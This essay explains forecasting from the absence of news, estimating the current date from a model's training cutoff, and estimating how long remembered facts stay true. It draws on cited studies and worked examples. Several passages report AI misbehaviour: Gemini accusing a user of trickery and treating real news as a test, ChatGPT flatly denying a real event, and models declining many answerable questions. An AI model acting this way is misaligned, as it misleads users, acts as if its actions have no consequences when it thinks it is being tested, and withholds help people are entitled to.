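The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows how an overestimated d can mislead searchers. The aircraft's two recorders carried acoustic beacons, and two ships listened for them for 31 days without success. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later used this silence to map where the wreck might be. They gave the sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range and each beacon an 80% chance of having survived.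 Allowing for the likelihood that both beacons would survive or fail together, they put the chance of detection at 77%. They therefore multiplied the probability of every location the ships had covered by 0.23 and rescaled the map, as in the reporting-chance formula.

The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the beacons, it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and that map gave the wreck's location a high probability. In hindsight, they recommend a joint distribution over beacon failure and location. For a single search, this gives the same map as the averaged 77%, provided that beacon failure does not depend on location. Unlike the average, it also updates the probability that the beacons have failed.

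An agent needs that second probability because it will rely on the same news feed again tomorrow. Suppose d is 0.8 because the feed has an 80% chance of working perfectly and a 20% chance of being dead. Six months without news of the treaty raises the chance that the feed is dead to only 23%. But if the feed has also carried nothing on ten unrelated subjects, each with an even chance of making news, the chance that it is dead is above 99%. The agent should then return to 30% on the treaty.

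An agent can also test whether its source of reports is working. During a later sonar search for a missing aircraft, the crew detected objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which confirmed that the sonar worked. An agent can likewise search for something that must have produced reports, or check whether any result is dated after its forecast. These tests are worthwhile because tools usually fail silently and agents treat an empty result as data. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reviews the earlier work that reported this. Explicit error messages help with other kinds of tool, but a search engine gives none when it fails to find a document.

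Agents can also react too strongly to a failed search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document supporting the correct answers from a searchable collection and left irrelevant and misleading ones. Every model tested then did worse than it had without search. Because the collection could no longer confirm a correct answer, finding no support there was not evidence against one. The agents did not know about the removal, though, so some loss of confidence was reasonable.

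### Reports that arrive late

So far d has been a single number, but news of an event from last week is less likely to have reached the agent than news of one from last spring. Let H(t) be the chance, judged at the time of the forecast, that the agent would have heard of the event by time t. The agent calculates H(t) by multiplying, for each past day, the chance that the event happened that day by the chance that a report would have arrived since, and then adding up the results. H(t) replaces d × F(t) in the formula.

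If a treaty register is complete but lists each signing exactly one month late, the agent on 1 July knows only that the treaty was unsigned on 1 June. It should assign a probability of 18.8%, the constant-hazard figure for seven remaining months. On 31 December the probability should still be 2.9%, and it reaches zero only at the end of January 2028.

Reporting delays matter most for short questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that generates daily questions about events that resolve the next day. If news of an event takes two days to appear, silence on such a question is not evidence. The system also uses separate teams of agents for searching and predicting. The predicting team works only from stored search results, so silence is evidence only up to the time of the search, even if the team makes its prediction much later.

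Silence about preparations is separate evidence. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt with an instruction for cases where 80% of the expected time has passed and no recent news suggests the event will happen soon. Suppose governments announce nine out of ten signing ceremonies exactly a month ahead. If an agent knows on 1 July that the treaty is unsigned, and has heard no announcement when it would have heard of any, it should cut the chance of a July signing from 2.9% to 0.3%. Its probability of a signing this year drops from 16.3% to 14.1%. The chances for later months don't fall, because no announcement for them was due yet.

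### What a user's question implies

An agent with no news source can still learn from the questions it receives, because people do not choose them at random. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already grade the prediction, the answer must be "yes", since "no" could not be certain until 2040. Tests that ask language models old questions can leak answers in the same way. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such test set had resolved early and required no forecasting.

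A user's question about the treaty is evidence of a signing, because a signing makes users more likely to ask. Suppose a user is three times as likely to ask "Have they signed the treaty?" if the governments have signed as if they have not. On 1 July, the disconnected agent assigns a 16.3% probability to the governments having already signed. The question multiplies the odds by three, which raises that probability to 36.9% and the probability of a signing by December from 30% to 47.2%. If the user instead asks "Why did they sign in June?", and that question is 50 times as likely if the governments have signed, the probability that they have already signed is 91%.

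In January 2026, chatbots made the opposite inference. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) recounts that *Wired* asked several of them about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the question's premise and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Silence in training data from 2024 has a d of zero for an event in 2026, so it gave no grounds for a denial.

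The question was some evidence that the event had happened, though people also ask about rumours and hoaxes. Suppose the agent gives such an unusual event a prior probability of one in 10,000. Even if people were 100 times more likely to ask the question when the event had happened than when it had not, the probability would rise only to about 1%. That would still not have justified a flat denial, and the answer was available online. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT was asked the same question, searched the web and answered correctly.

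### Learning the rate from silence

Even with perfect coverage, the estimate needs a further correction. The constant-hazard rule treats the hazard rate as known, so under it six months without news shorten the time left but are not evidence about how likely a signing was in the first place. Usually an agent's 30% also includes doubt about the process itself.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the talks are serious or that one government has secretly ruled out signing. Serious talks have a 60% chance of producing a signing within the year, at a constant hazard, so the total probability is again 30%. The chance of no signing in the first six months is 63.2% if the talks are serious and 100% if they are not. If the treaty is known to be unsigned by July, the probability that the talks are serious therefore falls from 50% to 38.7%. Serious talks would then have a 36.8% chance of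 producing a signing in the second half of the year, so the new forecast is 0.387 × 0.368, or 14.2%, compared with 16.3% under a known rate.

The size of this effect depends on how different the possible rates are. *Hazard and Survival* gives the example of a tumour that turns malignant at a rate of 1% a year in half of patients and 3% in the other half, an average of 2%. A year without malignancy is little evidence of which group a patient is in, so the estimated risk for the second year is 1.99%. The chance of no malignancy after 20 years is 68%, compared with 67% if every patient's rate were 2%.

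Hearing nothing is evidence about the rate only to the extent that the agent would have heard if the event had happened. If the probability of hearing, d, is 0.8, the treaty mixture gives 17.9% in July. If d is 0, it stays at 30%, and the talks are as likely to be serious as they were in January.

When the rate could take any value, a convenient choice is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with a shape a and a second parameter b, measured in units of time. Averaging over the possible rates gives the survival function S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a. If the event is known not to have happened by time t, the agent simply adds t to b, so

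P(event in the next x, given none by t) = 1 − ((b + t) / (b + t + x))^a

The expected hazard rate is a / (b + t), which shrinks as the quiet time t grows. *Survival Times and Probabilities* derives the case a = 1 for the future lifetime of a web service and notes that b acts like time already observed without the event. With a = 1, a 30% forecast of a signing within 12 months requires b = 28 months, so the agent's January opinion is equivalent to having already observed 28 months of talks without a signing.

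The three models differ only modestly within the year, but much more if somebody asks for a new 12-month forecast at the end of it:

| If the treaty is known to be unsigned | Known constant rate | Gamma, a = 1 | Half serious, half hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027: signing by 31 December 2027 | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 1 October 2027: signing by 31 December 2027 | 8.5% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| 1 January 2028: signing by 31 December 2028 | 30% | 23.1% | 17.1% |

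An agent that forecasts only once whether an event will happen by a given date loses little accuracy by treating the event's rate as known. But an agent that repeats a 30% forecast for the next 12 months every January ignores the evidence from earlier years. Each year without the event is evidence that the rate may be lower than the agent assumed.

### Laplace's rule in continuous time

The gamma formula is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. After n successes in N trials, the rule estimates the probability of success on the next trial as (n + 1) / (N + 2). This is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record, which keeps the estimate from reaching 0 or 1.

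Time spent waiting for an event does not divide naturally into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two fictional seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the past decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%. They disagree because their choice of unit gave them different probabilities for a quiet decade before they had any data, 1/2 for Ada and 1/11 for Byron.

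Sevilla and Erdil's replacement gives the same answer in any unit. After n events in a fixed observation period of length T, the chance of no event in the next t is

(1 + t/T)^−(n + 1)

With no events so far, this is T / (T + t), which is exactly one half for the seismologists. It is the gamma formula with a = 1 and no imaginary waiting time before the record starts. An agent that knew only that the treaty talks had run for 28 months without a signing would put the chance of a signing in the next 12 months at 30%. If the agent's 30% came from this calculation, it already accounts for those 28 months, and the agent must not count them again.

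The rule still assumes one virtual success, which makes it too optimistic about events that normally take a long time. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* shows how large this error can be for artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do nearly any cognitive task as well as a person. Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 91% chance of building it in the first ten years of trying if each year counts as a trial, and 99% if each month does. Davidson instead sets the first year's probability by looking at comparable projects. In the gamma formula with a = 1, a first-year probability of 1/300 corresponds to b = 299 years, so a decade without success hardly changes the estimate. Davidson also reserves some probability, 10% in the central case, for the event being impossible. A gamma distribution alone cannot express this, because it implies that the event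 eventually happens.

### Where to start the clock

Measuring T requires a starting date, and the treaty has several possible ones. Counting from the start of formal talks 28 months ago gives 30%. Counting from the first proposal of a treaty ten years ago gives 9.1%, and counting from a change of government three months ago gives 80%. The 80% is unreliable because three months is much shorter than the forecast period, a case in which Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule.

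Davidson starts counting when conditions have changed so much that earlier failures are weak evidence about the chance of success now. By that standard, the first proposal is too early if nobody negotiated for years afterwards, and the change of government qualifies only if it removed the main obstacle. In Davidson's own case, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raised the estimate for 2036 from 7% to 43%, though the range was much smaller with a realistic first-year probability.

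For a one-off event with a lasting result, it doesn't matter when the agent began watching. An agent that finds the treaty unsigned today knows that it was unsigned throughout the talks, even if nobody had asked about it before. Earthquakes leave no such lasting record, so the agent needs to know when reliable observations began. If it starts the observation period at the earliest earthquake it knows of, Sevilla and Erdil advise not counting that earthquake, because a period chosen this way always includes it.

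If two starting dates are defensible, the agent can give weight to both and update the weights as time passes without the event. With equal weight on starting dates three months and ten years before 2027, the agent begins the year with a 44.5% forecast that the treaty will be signed by the end of it. The later starting date made a signing by July much more likely, so if the treaty is known to be unsigned on 1 July, the weight on the earlier date rises to 74% and the forecast falls to 13.7%.

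## Estimating today's date from a training cutoff

Every calculation so far has used today's date. A language model has no clock, so another program has to put the date in its context, and this doesn't always happen. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps include the date in every conversation's system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. These prompts don't apply to the API, the interface through which programmers build their own agents. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one programmer told another that Google's API probably doesn't supply the date.

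An agent that isn't told today's date has to infer it from what the model learned in training, and that evidence suggests a date earlier than the real one.

### Why the cutoff looks like the present

Most text treats the moment of writing as the present. An article from March 2026 uses the past tense for 2025 and the future tense for 2027. A model trained to predict such articles learns to place the boundary between past and future close to its training cutoff.

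*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures this boundary by giving models the opening "In [year] there" and checking which next words are likely. "Was" and "were" imply that the year is past, while "is", "are" and "will" imply that it is present or future. The paper takes the first year for which the past forms are less likely as the model's current year. In 13 base models, which are trained only to continue text, this year differed from the true cutoff by about 10 months on average. An older method, which compares how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.7 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to nine months, and for one model whose data ended in December 2023 it gave January 2029.

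In a second task, the researchers prompted models for the current year in ten ways, such as requesting a story that begins with it. Base models' answers varied by prompt. One model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example answers, that model's answer was always 2023, the year its data ended and the most common year in the examples. When the researchers removed all years from the examples, the answer was 2021. When they shifted the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the answer shifted with them.

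The training data also underrepresents the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years and the cutoff excludes what they write later. If the amount of text still to be written about an event halves every six months, the training data contains only 11% of the eventual coverage of an event that happened one month before the cutoff, 50% for one six months before and 75% for one a year before. An agent that estimates its cutoff from how much it remembers about each period will therefore choose a date that is too early.

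The verb-tense task also implied too early a year for eight of the 13 models and too late a year for one. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for its small model Haiku 4.5. But a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025 as the same model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

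Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. When *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it gave September 2021, although OpenAI declares July 2024. September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, so the answer may come from training text about that model.

### Several cutoffs in one model

Pęzik and colleagues measured training cutoffs by asking models about news events. They selected 1,713 questions on events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, with answers that were hard to guess beforehand. They asked each model every question, graded the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical procedure to find dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

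xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024 and then dropped sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in two steps. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs come from separate stages of training, such as a large first stage followed by a smaller amount of newer text. The verb-tense task supports this for OLMo 2, an open model that its developers trained in two stages. In the smaller version, the implied year rose from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second.

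Separate stages are a weaker explanation for why at least 11 models from nine developers had their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training within a week of one another. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the models may have learned from the same collection of web text. Sonnet 4 also declined to answer 47% of the questions from its middle period, so part of its lower grade there may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

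The agent needs its latest training cutoff to estimate today's date, because today must be later than the newest event in the training data. Earlier cutoffs matter when it judges whether a particular memory is still true.

### From a cutoff to a date

An agent that has a reliable clock should use it. The software that runs the agent may insert the date, or an agent with command-line access can read the computer's clock in one step. The agent can check this date against its training cutoff, because a date earlier than the newest event in the model's training data must be wrong.

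Without a clock, the agent can look for dates in its surroundings. If those dates are correct, today cannot be earlier than the newest email, log entry or search result.

If the agent has no direct clues to today's date, it has to work forward from its training cutoff. It should start from the cutoff date its developer has published. If there isn't one, it should take the date of the latest events it has information about and add a few months, because training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. It should then add the usual gap between cutoff and release, and the time the model has probably been in use. Each of these is uncertain, so the result should be a distribution of dates with a best guess.

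The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release varies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two months after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a January 2026 cutoff for the previous model and a release on 9 June, a little over four months later. Among the older models that Pęzik and colleagues list, the gap from declared cutoff to release was about ten months for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 13 months for GPT-OSS-120B.

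A model's time in service is longer and harder to predict. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. In September 2026 the company still offered Haiku 4.5, about a year and a half after that model's reliable cutoff. Anyone can run a model with public weights for as long as they like.

Suppose an agent runs on a model whose training data ended on 30 June 2026. The agent assumes that the developer released the model two, five or eight months later, each equally likely, and that people use it evenly over the 12 months after release. The average time from cutoff to release is five months and the average time since release is six, so the best guess for today's date is 11 months after the cutoff, at the end of May 2027. There is an 80% chance that today is between early December 2026 and late November 2027. The probability that the year is 2027 is 81%, compared with 14%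 for 2026 and about 6% for 2028. June 2026, the date the agent would use if it did no calculation, has a probability of zero.

If a user asks this agent what year it is, "probably 2027" is a better answer than "I can't know".

The agent can also use the distribution to update the treaty forecast. Suppose it finds a note it wrote on 1 January 2027 that put the chance of a signing by the end of the year at 30%, and a user mentions that the governments have still not signed. Since the note was written in 2027, today can't be in 2026, and the best guess for today moves to late June. The agent then averages the constant-hazard figures over the possible dates, giving slightly more weight to early ones because the treaty was more likely to be unsigned then. The result is 16.7%, rather than the 30% it would have reported if it had ignored the time since the note.

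These figures depend heavily on the assumed time in service. If people used the model evenly for 24 months instead of 12, the best guess before finding the note would move from the end of May to the end of November 2027. But many users switch when a newer model comes out, which makes early dates more likely than an even spread implies. A builder who knows how long their own agents stay in use should use that figure instead.

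### What changes when somebody tells the model the date

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change the year that a model treats as current. They fine-tuned a small version of OLMo 2 on examples that had the year in the system prompt, then told it "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. When asked the year, the model gave the one it had been told in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

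Retraining on examples with shifted years did little better. In all eight retrained versions of the model, the stated year came within a year of the target, but the tense-implied year matched the target only once, for 2029. Editing the weights directly could move either year, but not both. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the tense-implied year within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

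The year a model states and the year its verb tense implies seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2, the researchers could change the verb's tense by replacing one small component of the model's internal activity at the end of the year's digits. They found no consistent location for the stated year, and the parts of the model that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

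Two other models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, showed the same split to different degrees. Both stated the year correctly every time when the system prompt gave it, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it in 1.1% of cases for the smaller model and 53.3% for the larger.

The 1.7% exact-match rate overstates the problem for an agent in ordinary use, because most of the target years were decades or centuries from the model's cutoff. The tense-implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six exact matches must have come from those 12 target years. The prompt therefore worked about half the time for years close to the cutoff.

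An agent that has the date in its prompt will probably repeat it correctly if asked, but this is weak evidence that it uses the date elsewhere, such as when it writes a search query or reads an old note. A builder can reduce the risk that the agent ignores the date by supplying both the date and the training cutoff, and by having the agent write down the time between them before it answers a question that depends on that interval.

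The experiments measured verb tenses and stated years, which do not show whether a model that correctly places the current date in July will lower the treaty's probability. They also did not include any of the leading commercial models.

### When a model rejects the true date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post: "The model refused to believe me". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look up the date, it accepted that the year was 2025 and described itself as suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock",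 according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Giving a model the date and a search tool does not always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a 2026 forum post, reproduces Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about real news. In one case the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence that the search results were simulated and somebody was testing it. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after using time and computation to reason about a hypothetical world. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a programmer reported that this earlier model dismissed dates in 2025 as a fault in the user's system clock. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often the failure occurs.

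A model that reasons this way starts out too confident that the present is close to its cutoff. Suppose a user says that it is 2027, and that users are 50 times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. An agent that had given 2027 a 1% chance should raise that only to 34%, so its continued suspicion would be consistent with its initial estimate. The agent in the worked example began at 81% and should end above 99%. Gemini 3 had no good reason to start with such a low probability, because models often come out most of a year after their data ends.

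An agent that mistakes current events for a test could get the date wrong, and it may also assume that its actions have no real consequences.

### What developers tell their models

Developers address both failures in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model its cutoff, the end of June 2026, and has a slot where software inserts the current date. The model should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. It should neither confirm nor deny claims it cannot check about events after the cutoff, a rule that ChatGPT's flat denial of Maduro's capture would have broken.

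Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash that its knowledge ends in January 2025 and that it must follow the supplied date when it writes search queries. The suggested text adds, "Remember it is 2026 this year." If a builder pastes that sentence into an agent's instructions, it will become false on 1 January 2027. Software should fill in the year, and the agent should read the clock again during a task that lasts for days.

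Some prompts also include individual facts. The programmer Simon Willison, who has tracked changes in Anthropic's prompts, quotes the one for Claude Opus 5 (Willison, 2026). It describes a suspension of access to two other Claude models in June 2026, after Opus 5's training data ended, and warns that things may have changed since the notice. The prompt for Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison points out that Anthropic dropped that line from the prompt for the next version, whose training cutoff was January 2026.

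All this guidance depends on someone supplying the date. For an agent without one, a comment under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that developers could give a model a written description of its situation during training. The description would explain that the model's knowledge will one day be months out of date, and that search results may then surprise it as much as they would surprise a person who had spent those months in a cave.

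## Estimating whether a remembered fact is still true

Once an agent has a date for today, or a distribution over possible dates, it can estimate whether Lind is still trade minister. It remembers that Lind held the post on some past day and must estimate whether anyone has taken over since. The calculation resembles the treaty forecast, with Lind's replacement as the event, but there is no deadline.

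In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) describe a fact that can change over time as a timeline of holders, each with a start and end date. A memory records the holder at one point on the timeline, and the agent must estimate whether that holder is still current. To do this, it identifies the kind of fact, estimates how long facts of that kind last, checks the memory's age and computes the chance that the fact is still true.

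### From the age of a memory to a probability

Suppose football coaches stay in a job for two years on average, with a constant hazard rate, and the agent remembers who coached a certain club 18 months ago. If L is the average tenure and m is the age of the memory, the chance that the coach is still there is

P(still true) = e^(−m/L) = e^(−18/24) = 47%

The other 53% is split among all the people who might have taken over, so the old coach is probably still the best single guess. An agent that has to name somebody should name this coach and give the date of its information.

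"Average" here means the mean. With a constant hazard and a mean of 24 months, half of all coaches leave within 17 months. If two years were the median instead, the answer would be 59%.

The formula assumes that the memory was correct. If the agent is only 80% sure of that, the chance that the coach has held the post without a break since then is 0.80 × 0.47, or 38%. Hearing of no departure is also evidence, as it was for the treaty. If the agent is certain of the memory and has followed sports news closely enough to have an 80% chance of hearing about any departure, hearing of none raises the probability from 47% to 82%.

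A fact in a model's weights is at least as old as the training cutoff, and often older, because older text can outweigh newer text. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's map. When asked about places whose change they had learned about, with no date in the prompt, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. For the other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5, the share ranged from 6% to 70%, and a post-reform date in the system prompt lowered that range to 0% to 38%. An agent should not assume that the first answer it recalls was correct at its cutoff. It can look for a newer one in its own memory, for example by asking itself who succeeded the officeholder it first recalled.

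If today's date is uncertain, the agent averages over the possible dates, as it did for the treaty. The agent with a training cutoff of 30 June 2026 and no clock had a best guess of 11 months since the cutoff, but the true figure could be anything from two to 20 months. For a coach who was in post at the cutoff, averaging gives a 64% chance that the coach is still there, and the best guess alone gives 63%, so the choice of method barely matters. For a fact that lasts three months on average, averaging gives 6.3% and the best guess gives 2.6%. A mayor who had to step down on 31 December 2026 might still be in office, because there is a 14% chance that it is still 2026, but the best guess alone would rule this out.

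### Finding the lifetime

The two-year tenure was an assumption, and real figures vary widely. CIES's *Two-thirds of coaches in the job for less than a year* (2026), from a football research group, reports that 65.2% of teams in 55 leagues had changed their head coach at least once in the past year. So a one-year-old memory of who coaches a team in these leagues is right about 35% of the time. If the rate of change is constant, an 18-month-old memory would be right 21% of the time.

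The chance depends heavily on the league. Only three of 16 clubs in Norway's top division had changed coach, which implies a 73% chance that the same 18-month-old memory is still true. In Cyprus all 14 had, so the raw rate would give any memory over a year old no chance of still being true. Laplace's rule instead gives a Cypriot coach a one in 16 chance of lasting a year.

Agents can also use statistics on how long current coaches have been in their jobs. If 20% of clubs have had the same coach for more than two years, a two-year-old memory of a club's coach is still right for those same clubs. *Appointed On Responsibility Sacked On Accountability* cites the 20% figure from a 2022 CIES survey of 89 countries. In the same survey, 39% of coaches had served less than six months, so a six-month-old memory was right for the other 61% of clubs.

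We can check the constant hazard against these numbers. The coaches in the survey had served 459 days on average. A constant hazard with that mean correctly gives a two-year-old memory a 20% chance of still being true, but it gives a six-month-old memory 67%, which is too high. It gives a one-year-old memory 45%, well above the 35% from 2026, though that figure comes from a different set of leagues.

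Mixing stable and unstable clubs explains at least part of the mismatch, and the pooled Polymarket data may show the same effect. An agent that knows which league a club plays in should use that league's record instead of a worldwide average.

### Fixed terms and elections

A constant hazard is a poor model for offices with fixed terms. Suppose a president began a four-year term in January 2025 and cannot stand again, and the agent's memory is from June 2026. For June 2028, a constant hazard with a four-year average gives a 61% chance that the president is still in office, although only death, resignation or removal could have ended the term by then. For June 2029, it gives 47%, although the correct probability is zero because the term ended in January.

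The agent should treat an election that an officeholder may win the same way as the treaty summit. Suppose it knows that Lind was trade minister on 3 March 2026. Ministers in that country have a 15% chance of leaving in an ordinary year, and a general election in early May 2027 gives each of them a 40% chance of keeping the same post. The chance that Lind is still minister is 83% just before the election, drops to 33% once the new government is in place, and is 32% by 1 July.

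*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) found outdated answers in older collections of test questions. Some had changed on schedule, such as the host city of the next Winter Olympics. Others had changed occasionally, such as India's environment minister, or through less predictable events, such as who is fifth in line to the British throne. An agent should check the calendar for scheduled changes. It can estimate whether a minister is still in office from typical tenures and any election dates. The line of succession depends on births, deaths and abdications, so the typical time someone holds a place in it is little help in predicting when a particular place will change.

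Language models can do at least the coarse part of this sorting, which is to judge whether an answer will change over time. Pletenev and colleagues tested 12 models on this task. The best scored about 0.88, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.64, but two scored worse than random guessing. A small model trained for the task reached 0.91. These tests didn't measure whether a model can estimate how long an answer will last.

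### Learning lifetimes from records

For many kinds of fact, nobody has published a table of typical lifetimes, so the agent's builder has to estimate them from dated records. With a constant hazard, the estimated mean lifetime is the total time observed, including intervals that have not ended, divided by the number of changes. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) lists the clubs of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, who started at his first in 2002 and joined new ones in 2003, 2009 and 2018. The three completed spells average 5.3 years. Adding the three years he had spent at the fourth club by 2021 gives 19 years and three changes, or 6.3 years per club. Ignoring unfinished intervals makes facts look shorter-lived than they are, because longer intervals are more likely to be unfinished.

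Edit histories mostly record additions and corrections rather than changes in the world. Shrinivasan and Razniewski examined 200 changes to entries on Premier League footballers in Wikidata, an open database of facts. Only 9% reflected a change in the world, while 62% filled in missing information and 29% corrected existing information. Estimating how long a fact stays true from all the edits would therefore give far too short a lifetime. Keeping only values with a start date inside the period studied worked much better. Of the changes selected this way, 83% were real-world changes, and the method found 87% of all the real-world changes.

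*Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to predict how long information stays valid to a 2012 system that sorted tweets into "read now", "read later" and "expired". Goel and colleagues trained models to predict a curve of validity over time for each statement. The area under the curve is always 1, so its height cannot be used as the probability that the statement is true on a given day.

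Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, came closer to the calculation an agent needs. They trained a model to predict how long a fact would stay true, then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the predicted chance that the answer had not changed since training. The test used 322 questions, about half of which had new answers by 2021. For one system trained on 2018 data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.13. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every question reduced the gap to 0.18, so much of the improvement did not depend on predicting how long each fact would last. GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

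### Different lifetimes for different kinds of fact

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fits lifetimes to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a patient and a treatment. A value's lifetime ends when a meaningfully different value replaces it. A repeated blood-pressure reading of 120/80 confirms the old value, while 145/95 replaces it. The method groups facts that change in similar ways and fits a Weibull curve to each group, counting values that nobody has replaced as having lasted at least until now. The chance that a value is still current is

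P(still true) = e^(−(age/τ)^κ)

where τ is the age at which 37% of values survive and κ sets the shape, like k in the treaty formulas. The method then adjusts τ for the setting and the individual, starting from the group's value when data are scarce.

In Karhade's worked example, τ is 4 days for a blood-pressure reading, 98 days for a cancer treatment and 3,847 days for a patient's mutation status. The contrast is sensible, but the numbers come from an artificial data set and are not medical findings. Karhade generated the data using lifetimes of 20, 245 and 2,981 days, so the method ranked the three correctly but underestimated the shortest by a factor of almost five.

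Records of 1,163 simulated patients gave a very different result for blood pressure. The group that included blood pressure had a median lifetime of 365 days, probably because the simulated patients had a check-up about once a year. A reading isn't replaced until somebody takes another, so lifetimes learned from records partly measure how often people check. An agent that trusted the 365-day figure would treat a months-old reading as current.

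The worked example also gives a treatment from 130 days ago a 27% chance of still being current, even though the database contains the treatment that replaced it. An agent should use a lifetime estimate only when it has no such evidence. Once it has seen the replacement, it should treat the old value as no longer current.

Using one lifetime for every fact can be worse than ignoring age. When Karhade ranked stored facts with a single decay rate, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.274 without time weighting to 0.015, because the rate pushed down permanent facts along with outdated ones. Separate lifetimes raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below the original. The test therefore strongly supports separate lifetimes over a single one, but does not show that they improve retrieval overall.

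Nearly all the groups of facts Karhade fitted, drawn from Wikipedia articles and simulated patients, had a falling hazard. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on fixed schedules. When the hazard falls, the agent needs to know how old the fact was when the memory was formed. If the fact had lasted for time s by then and the memory is now m old, the chance that the fact still holds is S(s + m) / S(s). On the curve for the main text of Wikipedia articles, a new passage has a 43% chance of surviving a year, and one that has stood for ten years has a 94% chance of surviving another year. Part of this pattern may again come from mixing stable and unstable facts. Wikipedia editors also often reword passages when nothing in the world has changed.

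### Can a model sense which of its facts have changed?

Pletenev and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer to a question can change, which suggests that low confidence is a poor sign that a fact has gone out of date. Elbadry and colleagues looked for a more specific signal inside the model. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts and put them to six models with training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies.

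Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model to separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as the model begins its answer. They graded the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95, while methods based on uncertainty or on signs of a wrong answer averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

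The weak result for uncertainty may partly reflect the models' many wrong answers about unchanged facts, since a model is often unsure when it makes up a name. Among facts the models did know, they were on average less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones. The difference was too small to rely on, because 31% of outdated answers came with more confidence than the typical correct answer.

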